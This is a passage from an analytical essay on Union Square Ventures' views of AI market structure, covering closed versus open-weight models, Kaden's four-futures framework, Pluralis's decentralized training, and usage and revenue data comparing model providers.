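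Monegro gave two reasons. Every company on a blockchain can read the same data, so customers can easily move from one cryptocurrency exchange to another, and no exchange can charge much. Users also need the protocol's own token. When its price rises, its holders have a reason to build products for the network, and those products attract users who need tokens, which raises the price again. He was building on posts Wilson and Albert Wenger had written the week before, so the firm's thinking was unusually close to Wilson's at this point.

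Eight years later the partners asked the same question about AI. In a September newsletter, USV (2024) described internal discussions of "Fat Models" and whether applications would keep any of the value. Companies with proprietary data that the models could not reach stood out to the team as an exception. The comparison with blockchains is loose, because AI models have no equivalent of the crypto token. A model company makes money by charging for access, and it can charge a lot only while customers have no equally good alternative.

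Rebecca Kaden developed the idea in *Four Futures*, which USV's thesis page dates to December 18, 2024. Her first axis is the speed of progress, which ranges from AI starting to improve itself explosively within a few years to plateaus delaying this by a decade or more.

Her second axis is openness, which she defines unusually, by who holds power and profit. A market is closed if a few companies with closed models are far ahead and can keep much of the profit. It is open if open models are nearly as good as closed ones, or if many closed models of similar quality compete hard. A market where ten companies sold equally good models would therefore count as open even if none released its weights, but that would not help a researcher who wanted to inspect a model or a hospital that wanted to keep patient records on its own computers.

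The two axes give four possible futures, each favoring different businesses:

| | Closed market | Open market |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | "Fat models": a few giant model companies, and the energy and infrastructure they need | "Actually open AI": many strong models whose agents trade with one another, perhaps in cryptocurrency |
| **Slow progress** | Niche models trained on specialized data, as in biotech, healthcare and robotics | Applications that become more valuable as more people use them |

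Kaden calls the bottom right corner of her framework familiar territory for venture investors, and Wilson's 2024 forecast of new products built on good models belongs there. She admitted the framework was oversimplified and did not say how likely each future was. It helps a firm plan its investments, but almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

### The Rebel Alliance

By June 2026, USV had argued against the Fat Models view in *The Rebel Alliance*, which 321converge's newsletter *The Next Big Thing* credits to Nick Grossman. On that view, a company that controls the best model can also own the agents, developer tools and consumer products built on it. Grossman thought investors were betting on this when they valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. He expected the business to split into layers instead, such as models, memory, identity and payments, with different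 companies best at each.

Much of Wilson's case is historical. IBM sold the mainframe as a complete system until the PC industry broke it up. The web broke up Microsoft's control of the desktop, and the internet broke up the telephone companies' networks. Apple built a highly integrated platform, but Android runs on over 70% of the world's smartphones. Amazon built a cloud business worth more than $100 billion, and specialists still built multibillion-dollar companies on top of it.

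These examples support a weaker conclusion than his. When the PC replaced IBM's integrated system, Microsoft and Intel became very profitable, which suggests that much of the power moved to another layer instead of spreading out. Apple has long earned more from phones than the companies that make Android devices, despite its smaller market share. Amazon kept its platform, and other companies did well building on it. A start-up investor only needs companies like these to do well, and they could do so even if the model companies kept most of the money.

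Grossman also named four current forces. Competition among models is fierce, and he estimated that frontier models lead by single-digit points on commercially important work, so customers have begun to compare costs and combine models. Agents have so many possible uses that no company can build the best product for all of them. Businesses that move AI from trials into daily operation want audit trails, control over their data and the ability to change suppliers. Agents also work across many companies' systems, which creates pressure for open interfaces. An agent that recommends a medical treatment, for example, might have to consult half a dozen systems.

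Day-to-day needs can also favor a large supplier. Mozilla lists ready-made security and health-privacy compliance as an advantage of closed models, and a hospital may prefer to sign one contract rather than several.

Other USV posts make related arguments. Weissman wrote about open source and "permissionless experimentation", the freedom to try an idea without asking a supplier. *History Rhymes?* compared the model companies to AOL in the 1990s and to the mobile carriers that once chose which services their customers saw. It argued that closed services like these almost always lose eventually, because more people can experiment on open systems. The mobile example is awkward, since Apple and Google replaced the carriers' menus with app stores that Wilson went on to criticize as monopolies.

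Carney, Weinberg and Hawes wrote *You don't own your memory* about AI memory, the information an assistant keeps about its user. They warned that a few companies could gather personal data into closed systems too useful to leave, and they wanted people to be able to move their memories between assistants. This proposal is close to Wilson's argument about who controls the database. In a 2025 follow-up on USV's blog, where the phrase "rebel alliance" first appeared, the three accepted that people would switch only to products that worked better.

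### Pluralis and decentralized training

In March 2025 USV and the crypto investor CoinFund led a $7.6 million investment in Pluralis, which is trying to train large models over the internet on computers with many different owners. Companies normally train such models in data centers, on expensive machines with very fast connections between them. Fortune (2025) reported that this limits the work to wealthy firms, which troubles people in crypto who believe in decentralization.

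Most decentralized projects put a complete copy of the model on every participant's system, train each copy on different data and combine the results. Long (2025), in *A Third Path*, explains why Pluralis, which he founded, instead divides the model, so each participant holds only some of the weights. The first computer processes a batch of training text with its part of the model and sends the intermediate results to the next, which does the same. The last computer measures how wrong the model's output was. Corrections then travel back through the chain, each computer adjusts its own weights, and the process repeats with more text.

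The difficulty is the amount of data that computers have to send each other, which Long puts at tens to hundreds of megabytes in each pass. Sending 100 megabytes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes eight seconds, and training repeats the exchange a huge number of times. Long called this an unsolved research problem in 2025, and said that all but one of the researchers he spoke to at the start had disagreed with him. Pluralis is now running training with many participants, but the leading open-weight models still come from individual companies.

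No participant has all the weights, so nobody can copy the finished model and run it elsewhere. Customers pay to use it through the network, and the people who contributed computing power or ideas share the revenue. USV calls this "actually open" because anyone can take part, but the model would not be open-weight because users could not download it.

USV also gave a safety argument for the investment, quoting Wenger: "The safest number of ASIs is 0. The least safe number is 1." Wenger thinks humanity's odds improve as the number of competing artificial superintelligences (ASIs) rises. This is a reason to fear a monopoly, but each additional system could also go wrong.

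Long, the founder of a company USV backs, disputes the idea that interchangeable models would prevent a monopoly. Over thirty years, kerosene became uniform in quality and fell from 26 cents a gallon to 5 cents, yet Standard Oil ended up with the whole market because it controlled distribution. If AI models become equally good, Long expects most people to use whichever one comes with the products they already have. His argument is a serious objection to Kaden's open future, and it is consistent with Wilson's prediction that Apple and Google would pass ChatGPT.

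### What a cheaper model is worth

Suppose an application brings in $100 of revenue (all figures here are invented). If only one company sells a good enough model, it might charge $40, leaving $60 for staff, marketing and profit. If several hosts offer an equivalent open-weight model, competition might push the price down to $10, leaving $90. Several closed models of equal quality could have the same effect, which is why Kaden counts both markets as open. USV's *Consumer Rebellion* describes builders testing models against each other to get the cheapest and best.

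The start-up may not keep the extra $30. Its rivals can buy the same cheap model, and if they all cut their prices, the savings go to their customers. To keep the money, the start-up needs another advantage, such as a network of users.

The example also depends on the open model being as good as the closed one. If it is worse and some customers leave, the start-up's revenue and model costs both fall. If the start-up loses more than a third of its revenue, it has less than $60 left after model costs and would have done better to pay the $40. A loss that large might come quickly for a company that drafts legal contracts but never for one that sorts customer emails.

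### Capability and price

Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on an index of AI progress on December 3, 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

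The gap has not narrowed steadily. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Raschka counted only models available to the public, so developers' private models may be further ahead.

A lag of a few months matters more when progress is fast, so Kaden's two axes are less independent than they look. Mozilla estimated that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, open models' 4.4-month lag means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. The gap also varies by task. On professional work graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on a chess-style rating, which corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

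Open models are clearly cheaper. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026) compared 358 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies. Closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much, and the ratio has shown no clear trend since 2023. The discount is smaller among the strongest models. In September, Mozilla put the best open model at 60% of the leading closed model's price.

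Developers of open models can raise prices too. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla called the first such increase for open models. Its customers could still look for another host running the same weights.

### Why usage and revenue differ

Open models lead on OpenRouter when usage is measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz (2026) put their share at 69.1% of the volume he could classify. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that the marketplace's total volume reached 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, up from about 7 trillion a year earlier.

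However, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 89% of AI start-up revenue by May 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*.

These figures are compatible, partly because OpenRouter's data covers only part of the market. It leaves out consumer apps such as ChatGPT, cloud platforms, and requests that customers send directly to a model's developer. It also leaves out companies that run open models on their own machines, so it misses some open use.

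Price accounts for much of the rest. If closed models cost 5.6 times as much per token, open models with 69% of the tokens would bring in less than 30% of the money even on OpenRouter, and many hosts and developers would have to share it.

Vercel, which hosts web applications, publishes usage and spending data for its own AI service. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models processed 29% of tokens in June but accounted for under 4% of spending, while Anthropic's models accounted for 61% of spending and 32% of tokens. In July, the open-weight models' share of tokens rose to 36% and their share of spending more than doubled to nearly 9%, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume*. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that by August open-weight models processed 56% of tokens and the average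 price per token had fallen by 23.2%.

The increase in spending is more encouraging for USV than the larger rise in tokens, because it may mean that customers have begun trusting open models with more valuable work. But the data cover only one month on one service.

The 89% figure does not settle the question either, because it measures revenue rather than profit. If an application earns $100 and pays Anthropic $40, both companies count that $40 as revenue. Still, the concentration is hard to reconcile with Kaden's open future, in which models "will not be able to capture much of the economics". Open models have become nearly as good as closed ones, which was one of her conditions, yet two companies still capture most of the revenue. Customers may be willing to pay heavily for a small advantage, or they may be slow to switch.

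Predictions that open models would ruin the leading companies have been wrong before. Axios suggested in early 2025 that DeepSeek could be an "extinction-level event" for venture firms that had bet everything on frontier labs, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue then grew enormously. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) see a difference this time because, they say, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, whereas newer open models can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic past $65 billion in annualized revenue.

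### Will companies keep releasing weights?

A price war among hosts helps customers but leaves little money for whoever trained the model. In the essay *Open Weight Durability*, an enthusiast for open models doubts that any company earns back the cost of the weights it gives away. The essay attributes the releases to overinvestment in AI, OpenAI and Anthropic's lead, prestige and lax regulation, all of which could change. A Chinese lab that overtook the American leaders would probably keep its weights private. Meta promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead.

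Companies that sell something else have a more lasting reason to publish models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and a robot maker could release a model to sell more robots. Amazon rents out computing power, so it may have a similar motive for releasing Ergo. But such a company only needs its free model to be good enough to help sell its main product, and that may not require keeping up with the most advanced models.

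Pluralis is meant to solve this problem by paying the people who train a model, but it doesn't let anyone download the model. If companies stopped releasing weights and Pluralis failed, competition among closed models could still support USV's thesis. But Wilson's 2024 enthusiasm was specifically for open-source models, and there would be much less to support it.

### USV's financial interest

USV will gain if Grossman is right. It invests in young companies, so it needs the giant model companies to leave room for others. It owns part of Pluralis, and The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026) reported that USV was joining an investment in Nous, another open-source AI lab. Grossman ended "The Rebel Alliance" by inviting founders to contact the firm, so the essay is partly an advertisement.

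However, the firm has also invested for a future dominated by closed models. Kaden listed four of its energy companies, Radiant, Blixt, Lydian and Glow, as suited to a future of closed models and fast progress, because giant models would need enormous amounts of power. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026) lists USV among the investors in Generalist AI, which builds AI models for robots. Kaden expected specialized businesses of this sort to do well if models were closed and progress was slower.

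USV's financial interest is a good reason to check its claims against figures from people with no stake in its companies, but it does not make the claims false. The same is true of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have warned that open models could be dangerous and would lose business to such models.
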